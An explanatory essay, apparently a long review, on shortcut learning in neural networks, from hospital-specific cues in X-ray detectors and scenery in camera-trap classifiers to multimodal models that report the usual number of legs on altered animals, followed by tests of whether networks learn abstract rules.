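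To test whether the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues varied the correlation between the two. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new pictures from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The networks therefore learned to use the hospital as a cue when it predicted the label. It is less certain that this made them perform worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana pictures showed pneumonia and the margins of error for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

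With the natural data, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score of the three in Indiana, though the difference may be due to chance. The shortcut had mainly inflated the estimate of its accuracy. A hospital that bought the detector because it scored 0.931 could reasonably have objected when it scored only 0.815, even if no better detector was available.

The differences in accuracy between hospitals also have other causes. A program labelled a Mount Sinai picture positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than the other two sources used. Most Mount Sinai pictures came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Even a detector that used no shortcut could lose accuracy when both the patients and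 the meaning of the label change.

### COVID-19 detectors and the letters in the corner

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors. Their first dataset took its positive X-rays from an online collection of 408, most of them cropped from scientific publications, and its negative ones from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used. The second dataset, meant to be fairer, combined 1,596 positive X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain with 96,270 X-rays from one hospital in Valencia.

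DeGrave and colleagues trained detectors on each dataset and tested them on both. One group of detectors had an average AUC of 0.992 on new pictures from its own dataset and 0.76 on the other dataset. The second group's average fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the detectors lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. Drawing the pictures from a single region hadn't prevented the problem.

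They then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so the size of the network didn't cause it. Pictures from publications might show unusually clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish picture as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

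To find the cues, the researchers mapped which pixels most affected the detectors' answers. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the left-right markers, and arrows drawn on published pictures. The researchers then edited X-rays to test these cues. In one negative X-ray, they replaced the marker with one from a positive X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%, and only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. The opposite swap lowered the positive X-ray's probability only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so other cues were also supporting that answer.

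Some of those other cues may have been medical. The researchers trained another network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones, and it changed the markers and borders but also clouded the lungs, as the disease does. They still concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance. The marker swaps are strong evidence of a shortcut, but "minority" is a rough estimate because no test isolated every cue from the other differences between the datasets.

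Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to respond to one property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate a dataset's positive cases from its negative ones, a model trained on that dataset can use the property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each separated the cases in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did so in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts based on properties that weren't tested.

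### Newer medical models

Training on several hospitals and many diseases at once hasn't removed the problem. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, built a program that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. They used it to test four existing models that detect many conditions at once. Adding one condition changed every model's scores for the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia. Even in Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points.

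Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut in which a model treats signs of one illness as evidence for every illness, since sick people often have several. But the editing itself explains some of the increases. Radiologists who checked the edited pictures found that the program often enlarged the heart when it was meant to show something else, in 35% to 50% of cases for most conditions and 92% for fluid in the lungs. A model that then reported an enlarged heart was right. This explains a higher score for a hernia less well, although a model might also be reacting to traces of the editing.

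Multimodal models may score well on questions about medical images without relying on the images. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case history with one or more images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 80.89% with the images and 67.56% without them. On questions from *JAMA*, the models' scores changed relatively little without the images.

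Age, symptoms and travel are legitimate evidence that a good doctor would also use, so a model that answers from the case history isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. But the result means that 80.89% can't be read as a measure of how well GPT-5 interprets medical images. A model could also have learned patterns in how people write such questions, and removing the image doesn't show whether it relies on those patterns or on medical knowledge.

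### Camera traps at new locations

A camera trap stays in one place and takes a picture when something moves. Its background hardly changes, so if one trap photographs mostly coyotes, a network can learn to associate that background with coyotes. Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) with pictures from 20 traps in the American Southwest. They trained Inception-v3, the network that mislabelled the bus, on some of the locations. Its error rate on whole pictures was about 19% at locations it had trained on and 41% at new ones.

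They also trained and tested the network on pictures cropped to the animal. The error rates were then about 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. Cropping cut the gap from 22 percentage points to about 11, as one would expect if the network had been using the scenery. It also made the animal larger in the frame, which probably helped at all locations. The error rate still more than doubled at new locations with most of the scenery gone, so the background can't be the whole explanation. A new camera trap may also be closer to the path, take more of its pictures at night, or photograph animals from angles that the old ones never did.

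In the follow-up *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues used 323 camera traps from several parts of the world and 182 species. A network with ordinary training labelled about 76% of the pictures correctly at traps it had trained on and 72% at new ones. The drop was larger when each species counted equally, which matters because ecologists often care most about rare animals. On such a measure, which combines missed animals with false alarms, the score fell from 47 to 31 out of 100. The mix of species also varies between traps, so this drop reflects changes in both the scenery and the animals present.

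Unlike the cut-and-paste experiments, neither comparison changes the background while keeping the animal fixed. The crops come closest, and they support the conclusion that scenery causes some of the errors at new sites.

### Established causes and guesses on the road

Official crash investigators can examine a car's logs, so their reports are the best place to look for a confirmed shortcut in driving. The best-known investigation of a self-driving car found a failure in classifying a pedestrian and predicting her path, rather than a shortcut. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", it discarded her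 earlier positions when predicting her path.

The system's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The Board described this as a gap in the design, not as something a network had learned from its training data, although it resembles a spurious correlation between pedestrians and crosswalks. The Board determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone.

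Waymo's problem with school buses resembles the photograph that began this dispute more closely, but only on the surface. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car passing a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. By the regulator's account, the car first stopped and then drove around the bus. Waymo recalled its software that December.

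A car that stops for a school bus and then steers around it has at least detected something in its way. The failure was in not continuing to wait, as drivers must for a stopped school bus even when there is room to pass. The cause could have been a missed signal, a badly applied rule or a prediction about what the bus would do next. The regulator doesn't attribute the failure to a spurious correlation, so it doesn't belong on a list of shortcut failures.

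In other cases, the cause of the failure is a guess. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, includes a post by @ISusmelj (2022) about a Tesla that misidentified a horse-drawn carriage. @ISusmelj presents this as an example of trouble with out-of-distribution data and wonders how many carriages the model saw in training. The guess is sensible, but no investigation supports it, and too few carriages in training would not by itself mean that the model relied on a shortcut.

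### Why nobody can give a rate

We can't tell from these examples what share of errors in real use come from shortcuts. Researchers study systems they already suspect, and incident databases contain only what someone noticed and reported. A company that finds a shortcut before release has little reason to announce it. To calculate a rate, someone would need access to the system, a representative sample of its errors, and a way to test what caused each one.

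Such access is rare even in published research. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers tend to publish directions for making a model instead of the trained model. Training involves chance, so the same directions can produce different models. His team therefore built and audited hundreds of its own. Their findings show what the common directions produce, but not what any particular hospital was using. Few hospitals may have been using such models, since *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models. It names shortcut learning as a major reason.

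Comparing accuracy at old and new sites is much easier, but it can mislead in both directions. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 detector on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUC fell from 0.76 on the first set to 0.67 on the second, which covered a period ending almost a year later. The patients, the treatments or the virus might have changed, but the two figures don't show which of these mattered or whether a shortcut was involved.

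A shortcut can also work equally well on the training data and on outside data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex from X-rays in both of their datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, a detector could use sex to predict the disease more accurately without detecting any sign of it, and an outside test would not reveal the shortcut.

Zech and colleagues give an example that matters more to patients. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. Suppose that at every hospital, 80% of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A detector that looks only for tubes will find 80% of the cases in tests at any hospital. But in an emergency department, it will miss the patients who haven't been treated yet.

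## Knowing what an object is for

A doctor who knows that a chest tube drains air from around a collapsed lung also knows that an untreated patient won't have one. Similarly, snowplows appear on snowy roads because they clear snow, and this correlation may have misled Inception-v3. Someone who knows the reason for the correlation can also see that being on a snowy road doesn't make a bus able to clear snow.

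Knowing the purpose also helps with cases that nobody has photographed. A driver behind a plow can expect it to keep to the road and leave a ridge of snow along the side. Someone who has never seen a farm tractor with a steel sheet chained to its front can work out what the sheet is for. If a town's only plow breaks down, a mechanic can judge whether a wooden board bolted to a truck would work. The board has to sit close to the road, reach across the wheels, stand at an angle so the snow slides to one side, and be strong enough not to snap in a drift.

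### Shape and function in children's naming

Psychologists use invented objects to study how people use functional knowledge, because even small children already know a lot about familiar objects such as spoons. Landau, Smith and Jones (1988), in *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*, showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults a new object with a made-up name, then asked which other objects had the same name. Both children and adults favoured objects of the same shape over objects of the same size or texture. In *Object Shape, Object Function, and Object Name* (1998), the same psychologists also told people what the objects were for. Adults then took function into account, but young children largely kept naming by shape.

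By contrast, the two-year-olds in Kemler Nelson and colleagues' *Two-Year-Olds Will Name Artifacts by Their Functions* (2000) learned what a new object did, and then tended to extend its name to objects that could do the same thing rather than to objects that merely looked similar.

The kind of object probably explains much of the disagreement. Kemler Nelson and colleagues used objects whose visible structure showed a child how they worked. When the link between form and function is arbitrary, shape is the safer guide to a name. A child may also understand what an object does and still think that names go with shapes, so a naming test can underestimate functional knowledge. Still, the results suggest that children often start from shape, which is a good shortcut for tools because a tool's shape limits what it can do. Children can give up that shortcut when they see how an object works, which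 a set of labelled photographs doesn't show a network.

### What a cheese grater's form reveals

The connection between an object's form and its purpose is central to Marcus and Davis's criticism of AI. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 25*, the host reads out a passage from their book *Rebooting AI* about a young child who sees a cheese grater for the first time. The child can work out why the holes have sharp edges, where the cheese falls through and which part to hold. According to the book, no AI system of the time properly understood how an object's shape relates to its function.

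Knowing a grater's structure isn't enough to know what it is for. In the AI Podcast interview, Marcus said that a game designer could build a grater so exact that a cartoon character could fly through its holes. The model would contain every measurement but nothing about how to hold the cheese against the grater. Sorting objects into categories doesn't help much either. A program can infer that a bottle shouldn't have a hole from the rules that bottles are vessels and vessels shouldn't have holes. But rules like these don't explain why a grater needs holes, because that depends on what happens when someone pushes cheese across them.

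On the Jim Rutt Show, Marcus also cited evidence from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He had GPT-2 complete a sentence about roughly how much water is left when a water bottle breaks and loses all its water. One answer was 200 gallons and another was six to eight drops of beer. A current language model can complete the sentence sensibly and explain what a snowplow is for and why the blade is curved, so the dispute has moved to whether a multimodal model uses the knowledge it can state in words when it processes a picture.

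### People rely on expectations too

Using the surroundings to recognise an object isn't a defect in itself. In *The Effects of Contextual Scenes on the Identification of Objects* (1975), the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed people a scene, such as a kitchen, and then flashed an object for a fraction of a second. After seeing the kitchen, they identified a loaf of bread more accurately than a mailbox of similar shape. This habit is useful in ordinary life because a kitchen is much more likely to contain bread than a mailbox.

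Expectations can also make people miss what is in front of them. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for instance giving a bird a third leg or a dog a fifth. They showed 78 people ten animals each, half of them altered, and asked them to count the legs. Each person saw all ten pictures for the same length of time, between 0.2 and 2 seconds.

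| Viewing time | Right on normal animals | Right on altered animals | Gave the usual number for altered animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 93.3% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 98.8% | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| 1 second | 97.9% | 82.9% | 14.3% |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 93.8% | 5.0% |

With 0.2 seconds to look, people gave the usual number of legs in about two thirds of their mistakes. Recognising a dog was enough to suggest "four", and they hadn't had time to check. With two seconds, they nearly always noticed the extra leg. The groups were small, with 16 to 28 people each, but the trend is steady, and extra time also helped in the earlier results on unusual poses.

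People start by expecting what is usual and correct that expectation when the picture shows something else. A viewer who sees a snowy road can reasonably expect a plow, as long as they then look for a blade.

### Models that count the legs they expect

Vo and colleagues gave the altered pictures to five multimodal models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The models identified the familiar subjects in the unaltered pictures and counted their parts without error. On altered animals, they counted the legs correctly 2.1% of the time, and about 94% of their answers gave the normal number. When a car maker's logo had an extra or missing part, they were right 0.4% of the time.

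Average accuracy was 17.05% across all seven kinds of picture, including flags, chess sets and optical illusions. This overstates how well the models did, because the questions about illusions had yes-or-no answers and guessing would get half of them right. Without the illusions, the average is about 11%. When the models were shown a normal animal beside the altered one, they correctly answered in only 11.8% of cases that the two had different numbers of legs.

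GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later, raised the average to 30.7%, scoring 84.7% on altered chess sets but only 4.8% on animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found a similar weakness with different pictures. GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on unaltered pictures but 15.1% on altered ones, and nearly all its errors matched what is usually true. But the weakness, whatever its cause, doesn't affect every kind of subject equally. On altered pictures from industry, GPT-5 scored 85.1%, higher than its 72.6% on the unaltered ones.

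Among studies that test models in this way, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest models. It uses 554 pairs of pictures in which one picture shows the usual number of some part and the other shows a different number, such as a car with six wheels or a rabbit with four ears. The 16 models chose from four possible answers. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of their errors on altered pictures they chose the usual number. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, had the best score on altered pictures, 64.6%.

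The rise from 17% to nearly 50% does not measure a year's progress, because the pictures differ and guessing among four answers already gives 25%. Alzahrani and colleagues normally turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, but turning it on for four models raised their average accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points.

The human score of 97.5% on altered pictures in this study also needs careful interpretation, because it comes from a majority vote among 25 people for each picture. If each person were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right on about 98% of the pictures. Vo and colleagues scored people individually, and their figure of 93.8% after two seconds is better evidence that individuals find such pictures easy.

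Alzahrani and colleagues found that models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual number of parts 64% to 67% of the time when one was removed and 22% to 36% when one was added. Overlooking a missing part is the worse error when judging what an object can do. A truck with two plow blades may still clear a road, but a truck whose blade has fallen off can't, and a model that counts the missing blade as present would misidentify the truck as a working plow.

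### Where the evidence in the picture goes

A model could give the wrong count because it failed to detect the extra leg or because it detected the leg but still gave the usual answer. Vo and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. Like many multimodal models, it has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write an answer. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time. The complete model was right 49.7% of the time, about as good as guessing, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

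Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it. The result supports this but doesn't prove it, because an image generator added the fifth legs. The classifier trained on thousands of these pictures, so it may have learned to detect traces of the editing, which would itself be a spurious correlation. The complete model also had trouble when learned associations couldn't mislead it. It distinguished four plain rectangles from five only 65.5% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the classifier, so part of the failure is ordinary weakness at counting.

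Alzahrani and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism that gives some parts of a model's input more weight than others. In one model, the parts to be counted got 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Increasing that attention improved accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models, even though it added no information. Blurring everything except the counted parts improved it by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some pictures had been altered. These gains suggest that the models had evidence they weren't using. But each change recovered only about a tenth of the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures, and the gain from attention is an upper estimate because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

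The strongest evidence that models can overcome the habit comes from models that had learned to point. Moondream, with only two billion parameters, marks the position of each item, and the program then counts the marks. It was right on 74.4% of the altered animals, compared with 2.1% for the much larger commercial models. Molmo-72B was right on 90.1% of them when it used pointing, but it didn't point on every picture, and the ones where it did may have been easier. Pointing doesn't help with every kind of image, since Moondream got almost none of the altered game boards right. But the animals' legs were evidently visible enough for a model to count when it had to locate them one at a time.

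These failures are almost the reverse of the one Marcus saw in the bus photograph. He objected that Inception-v3 lacked knowledge about snowplows. The multimodal models have learned that dogs have four legs, but this fact influences their answers too much. A person who knows how many legs a dog has is more likely to notice a fifth, because it conflicts with what they know. These models seem to use the same fact mainly to predict the answer.

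### Snowplows and snowdrifts

Accompanying objects can also mislead multimodal models. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such cues in *SpurLens*. For each object category, GPT-4 proposed things that often appear with the object, and an object detector ranked photographs by how clearly each thing was visible. The researchers then asked a model whether the object was in each photograph, and compared its answers for the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs.

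Across 100 ImageNet categories, the five models recognised objects an average of 6.7 to 17.7 percentage points less often when the accompanying cue with the largest effect in each category was missing. False alarms were more common when the cue was present. GPT-4o-mini reported an absent object in 5.2% of pictures with the cue and 0.2% of those without it.

Snowplows were among the 100 categories. The table shows the strongest cue for each model, first in pictures with a snowplow and then in pictures without one.

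| Model | Strongest cue for recognising a snowplow | Drop in recognition without it | Strongest cue for a false "snowplow" | Rise in false alarms with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | Utility pole | 2.0 points | Shovel | 8.7 points |
| Qwen3.5 | Snowdrift | 6.7 points | Utility pole | 2.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 | Road | 8.0 points | Glove | 0.7 points |
| LLaVA 1.6 | Snowdrift | 21.3 points | Shovel | 8.7 points |
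| GPT-4o-mini | Snowdrift | 6.0 points | Shovel | 3.3 points |

Snowdrifts helped recognition the most in three of the five models, as we would expect from Marcus's explanation of the bus error, but the effect was large only in LLaVA. Each figure compares two groups of 50 pictures, with three questions per picture, so GPT-4o-mini's six-point difference amounts to nine answers out of 150. Picking the largest of many differences also overstates the effects. Hosseini and colleagues compared their overall results with random rankings and concluded that the effects were real, but a single two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

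The false alarms fit the snow explanation less well. Snowdrifts were a possible cue for every model, but they weren't the strongest cause of imaginary snowplows in any of them. In three models, a shovel had more effect. This could reflect how often the words "snow" and "shovel" occur together in text, or a trace of functional knowledge, since shovels and plows do the same job. The test doesn't show what would happen with the overturned bus, because the 100 categories included snowmobiles and dog sleds but no school buses.

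The ranking method has its own weakness, because it compares different photographs, which may vary in more than the cue. For baby pacifiers, the strongest cue in every model was a "teething toy", with effects of 40 to 75 points. An object detector might well mistake a pacifier for a teething toy, and the ranking would then partly sort the pictures by how visible the pacifier was. People who checked the detector's output on ImageNet agreed with it 90% of the time, so such mistakes can't explain all the effects, but they could explain some of the largest.

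Hosseini and colleagues also partly disagree with Vo and colleagues about where the errors start. They trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, without any language model, and recognition still dropped by about 6 points on average when the accompanying cues were missing. The two findings are compatible because counting legs and recognising a plow depend on different information, so an encoder can register an extra leg and still confuse an object with its usual surroundings.

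### Two readings and how to separate them

One interpretation of these results is that a model's stated knowledge is disconnected from its perception. A model that can describe a dog in detail but reports four legs on a dog with five appears to have learned the description separately from the appearance. The best evidence for this is that the models failed to notice the difference between two animals shown side by side, which should have been easy if the description guided their perception.

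The other interpretation is that text and images together can teach what objects are for, and that models fail because of how they examine images and when they check them. The models that point support this view. So does o4-mini, which could crop and enlarge the pictures but did so for only about 30% of the questions. It got 51.6% of those questions right, compared with about 25% overall. It chose when to use these tools, so the comparison exaggerates their benefit.

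Neither reading has much direct support as a claim about *function*, because nearly all these tests are about counting an object's parts or detecting whether it is there. *MacGyver* (Tian et al., 2023) comes closer, with more than 1,600 written problems that call for using everyday objects in unusual ways. The language models of the time attempted a wide range of problems but often proposed physically impossible actions. This suggests the models had learned what people usually do with an object better than why it works. Those models are now old, and because the problems were in words, the results don't show how a model would interpret a picture.

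A better test would change whether an object can do its job while keeping its appearance and surroundings much the same. One pair of rendered images could show a truck with its blade touching the road and the same truck with its blade fixed half a metre above the road. Another pair could show a tractor with a steel door bolted across the front and the same tractor with the door hanging from one hinge. Each vehicle would appear both on snow and on dry asphalt. The model would have to judge whether the vehicle could clear ten centimetres of snow from a road.

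Two further questions would help explain a wrong answer. One would ask only about what is visible, such as how far the blade is from the road. The other would describe the vehicle in words, without a picture, and ask whether it could do the job. Suppose a model gets 95% of each kind of question right. If it can combine the two abilities and its errors are independent, it should judge at least about 90% of the pictures correctly (0.95 × 0.95). If half the vehicles would work and it judges only half the pictures correctly, it does no better than guessing. That would be strong evidence for detachment, because the model can see the blade and reason about blades but doesn't use what it sees to judge whether the vehicle would work. If it called more vehicles useful when they stood on snow, it would be relying on the scenery when it should rely on the blade.

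A score near 90% would support the other reading only if the objects were new. People have written a lot about scraping ice off a windscreen with a credit card, so a model could get that one right from memory. The invented objects that Kemler Nelson and colleagues gave to two-year-olds avoid this problem, since nobody has written about what they are for. If a model could look at such an object, work out what it does and pick a different-looking one that would do the same job, it would have learned something about purpose beyond which words and pictures usually appear together.

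## Tests for causal and structural knowledge in trained models

*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) tested whether networks had learned a rule by giving them unfamiliar cases. Marcus trained them to copy strings of ten binary digits. A network trained on all 1,024 possible strings copied them correctly. Another, trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, did not learn to copy odd numbers. Given ten 1s, it output nine 1s followed by a 0.

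People who see a few even examples nearly always copy the final 1 of an odd number. But Marcus stresses that the network's answer is reasonable, since every training output ended in 0. "Copy the string" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" fit the training data equally well. This is the same problem as with snow and blades, except that here people overwhelmingly prefer the first rule.

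### Why the last digit stays at zero

Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, gives a shorter example with four digits, in which the network turns 1111 into 1110. The cause is easiest to see in a network that connects each input digit directly to each output digit. In each training step, the weight from an input to an output changes by

learning rate × error signal of the output × activity of the input.

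The last input digit is 0 in every even number, so this product is always zero for the weights on that digit, and they keep their random initial values however long training continues.

Meanwhile, the network learns to output 0 for the last digit. Suppose training has given this output a constant term of −3 and a weight of −1 from each of the first three input digits, while its weight from the last input digit is still at its starting value of 0.1. For the input 1111, the total is −3 − 3 + 0.1 = −5.9, which the logistic function turns into about 0.003, so the output rounds to 0. The last weight would have to exceed 6 for the output to round to 1, but training never changes it from 0.1.

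The network has learned to copy the other three digits, but that doesn't help with the fourth. The error signal for an output digit depends on that digit's own target, not the others'. Marcus calls these two properties *input independence* and *output independence*. Extra layers don't remove the problem, because the connections from the last hidden layer to each output digit are still trained separately. He also varied the learning rate and the number of hidden units, but neither change helped.

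Training on the missing digit in another task didn't help either. Marcus trained a network to copy both even and odd numbers, then trained it on only even numbers to reverse the order of the digits. It failed to reverse odd numbers. Similarly, he found that a network that had learned to complete "a rose is a" and "a tulip is a" did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

*Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) presents a formal framework and uses it to show that some learning algorithms can't extend a rule about two things being identical to new cases unless they train on nearly every possible input.

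A symmetry argument shows how a network can learn which training words to accept without learning the rule that both letters must match. Suppose a network learns to accept AA and BB and to reject AB, with a separate input unit for each letter in each position. The letters Y and Z never appear in training. If we exchange the units for Y and Z in the second position only, every training example stays the same, but the test word YY becomes YZ. A training procedure that treats all input units alike will therefore favor YY over YZ only through chance differences in the starting weights.

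The argument depends on how the letters are encoded. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) reports that a network with one unit per letter could not apply the rule to new letters, while one that represented each letter by a pattern across several units partly succeeded. These patterns can overlap, so training on A may adjust some of the connections that Y also uses.

### Networks that copy the last digit

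Some networks avoid the problem. Marcus describes one that represents an entire number by the activity of a single unit, with one connection to a single output unit. If training sets that connection's weight to 1, the network copies every number, odd or even. But it can learn little beyond simple arithmetic relationships, and could not, for example, learn to match people's places in a phone book to their telephone numbers.

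A more useful solution is to make the network apply the same weights at every position. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) trained two networks to copy the 16 even five-digit binary numbers, then tested them on the 16 odd ones. The fully connected network averaged 12% on the odd numbers over 100 runs, perhaps because its untrained starting weights sometimes happened to give the right digit. The convolutional network scored 100% because it shared its weights across positions, so what it learned about copying the first four digits also applied to the fifth.

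Marcus had anticipated this kind of answer. When one critic suggested moving a small network along the string and copying one digit at a time, Marcus replied that this would build a symbolic copying rule out of a network, and so was no alternative to symbols. By a *symbolic* system he means one that operates on variables, as algebra does with x, and treats every value of x alike. In 1998 he claimed that the machinery for this has to be built into a network, because ordinary training would not produce it. He has never claimed that a network can't do it.

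Mitchell and Bowers's experiment doesn't settle that claim, since they built in the sharing themselves. The sharing also works only for the transformation the engineers chose. Convolution lets a network apply what it has learned in one part of a picture to another part, but it doesn't do the same for rotations. Inception-v3, a convolutional network, still failed on the overturned bus.

### Rules over arbitrary words

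Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, were not designed to manipulate variables. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether one of them, Llama3-70B, had learned to do so anyway. They gave it two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. In the pattern ABA, the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp six lamp". In ABB, it repeats the second. The words were random, so knowing which words usually occur together did not help. Llama3-70B completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time.

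Marcus and colleagues had used such patterns in 1999 with seven-month-old infants. After hearing two minutes of nonsense sentences such as "ga ti ga", the infants paid more attention to sentences that broke the pattern than to sentences that followed it, even though all the syllables were new.

A correct answer doesn't show how Llama3-70B found it, so Yang and colleagues copied parts of the model's internal activity from one prompt into another. For example, "lamp six lamp" and "six lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but the word plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. Copying a component's activity at that last position should change nothing if the component represents only the word, but should make the model switch to the other pattern's answer if it represents the role.

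The researchers found components that passed this test and proposed that they work in three steps. Components in early layers mark each word's role by comparing it with the other words in its example. Those in the middle layers determine which role comes next, and those in later layers retrieve the word that has that role in the unfinished example. Switching these components off also made the model worse at the task.

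This closely resembles the mechanism Marcus thought a network would need, which keeps variables separate from their values, connects the two, and applies the same operation to any value. Llama3-70B learned the three steps without engineers building them in. But the task is very simple, and a model that uses variables for ABA patterns may still rely on associations when it answers a medical question or identifies a bus.

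### When training produces the rule and when it produces a shortcut

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on similar patterns to control what the networks saw. To test whether a network represented roles, they averaged its internal activity for a word in role A and for a word in role B, then replaced one average with the other. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts in which this made the network give the other pattern's answer. A network that uses abstract roles should have a flip rate near 100%.

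| What the researchers varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | About 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | All | About 0% | None | 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

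The second row of the table shows an experiment on spurious correlation. When every word always had the same role in training, a network could learn each word's role separately and ignore the relationships between words. Networks trained this way scored almost perfectly on new examples with the same bias, just like the unbiased networks. The drop in flip rate from 98% to almost zero was therefore not visible in their test scores.

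Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that words that had always been A in training became B. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words and two patterns failed this test if every training word had a fixed role. Networks with larger vocabularies passed it at every level of bias. The same correlation was present in both cases, but memorising a role for each word becomes less practical as the vocabulary grows.

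More training also helped in some cases. For the smallest vocabularies, the flip rates in the table were measured when a network first reached 95% accuracy. They rose sharply when training continued long past that point. A network can therefore begin with a shortcut and later learn a rule, although in this experiment the training data didn't contradict the shortcut and the rule was simple.

Li and Webb found the same mechanisms in multilayer perceptrons, the plain kind of network that failed Marcus's test. With a large enough vocabulary, these networks could also handle words in reversed roles. These results count against Marcus's claim that such mechanisms must be built in. They don't contradict his result with even numbers, because every word had appeared in training, whereas the final 1 in his test had not. They also support part of his criticism, because networks trained on narrow data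 got high scores without learning the rule.

### The board inside an Othello network

A model of a situation has to track more than two roles. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. They gave the network only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", without the board or the rules.

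The researchers recorded the network's internal activity after each move and trained a second, small network to predict from it whether each square was empty, black or white. This method, called *probing*, worked well. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the Othello network might not use it. The probe might even do part of the calculation itself, working out the board from a record of the moves.

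They therefore altered the activity until the probe reported a different board, such as one with a black disc in place of a white one. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it shows the network used the board to predict moves. In follow-up work, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe could read the board if the discs were labelled "my disc" and "your disc" instead of black and white. This makes it less likely that the probe was calculating the board itself.

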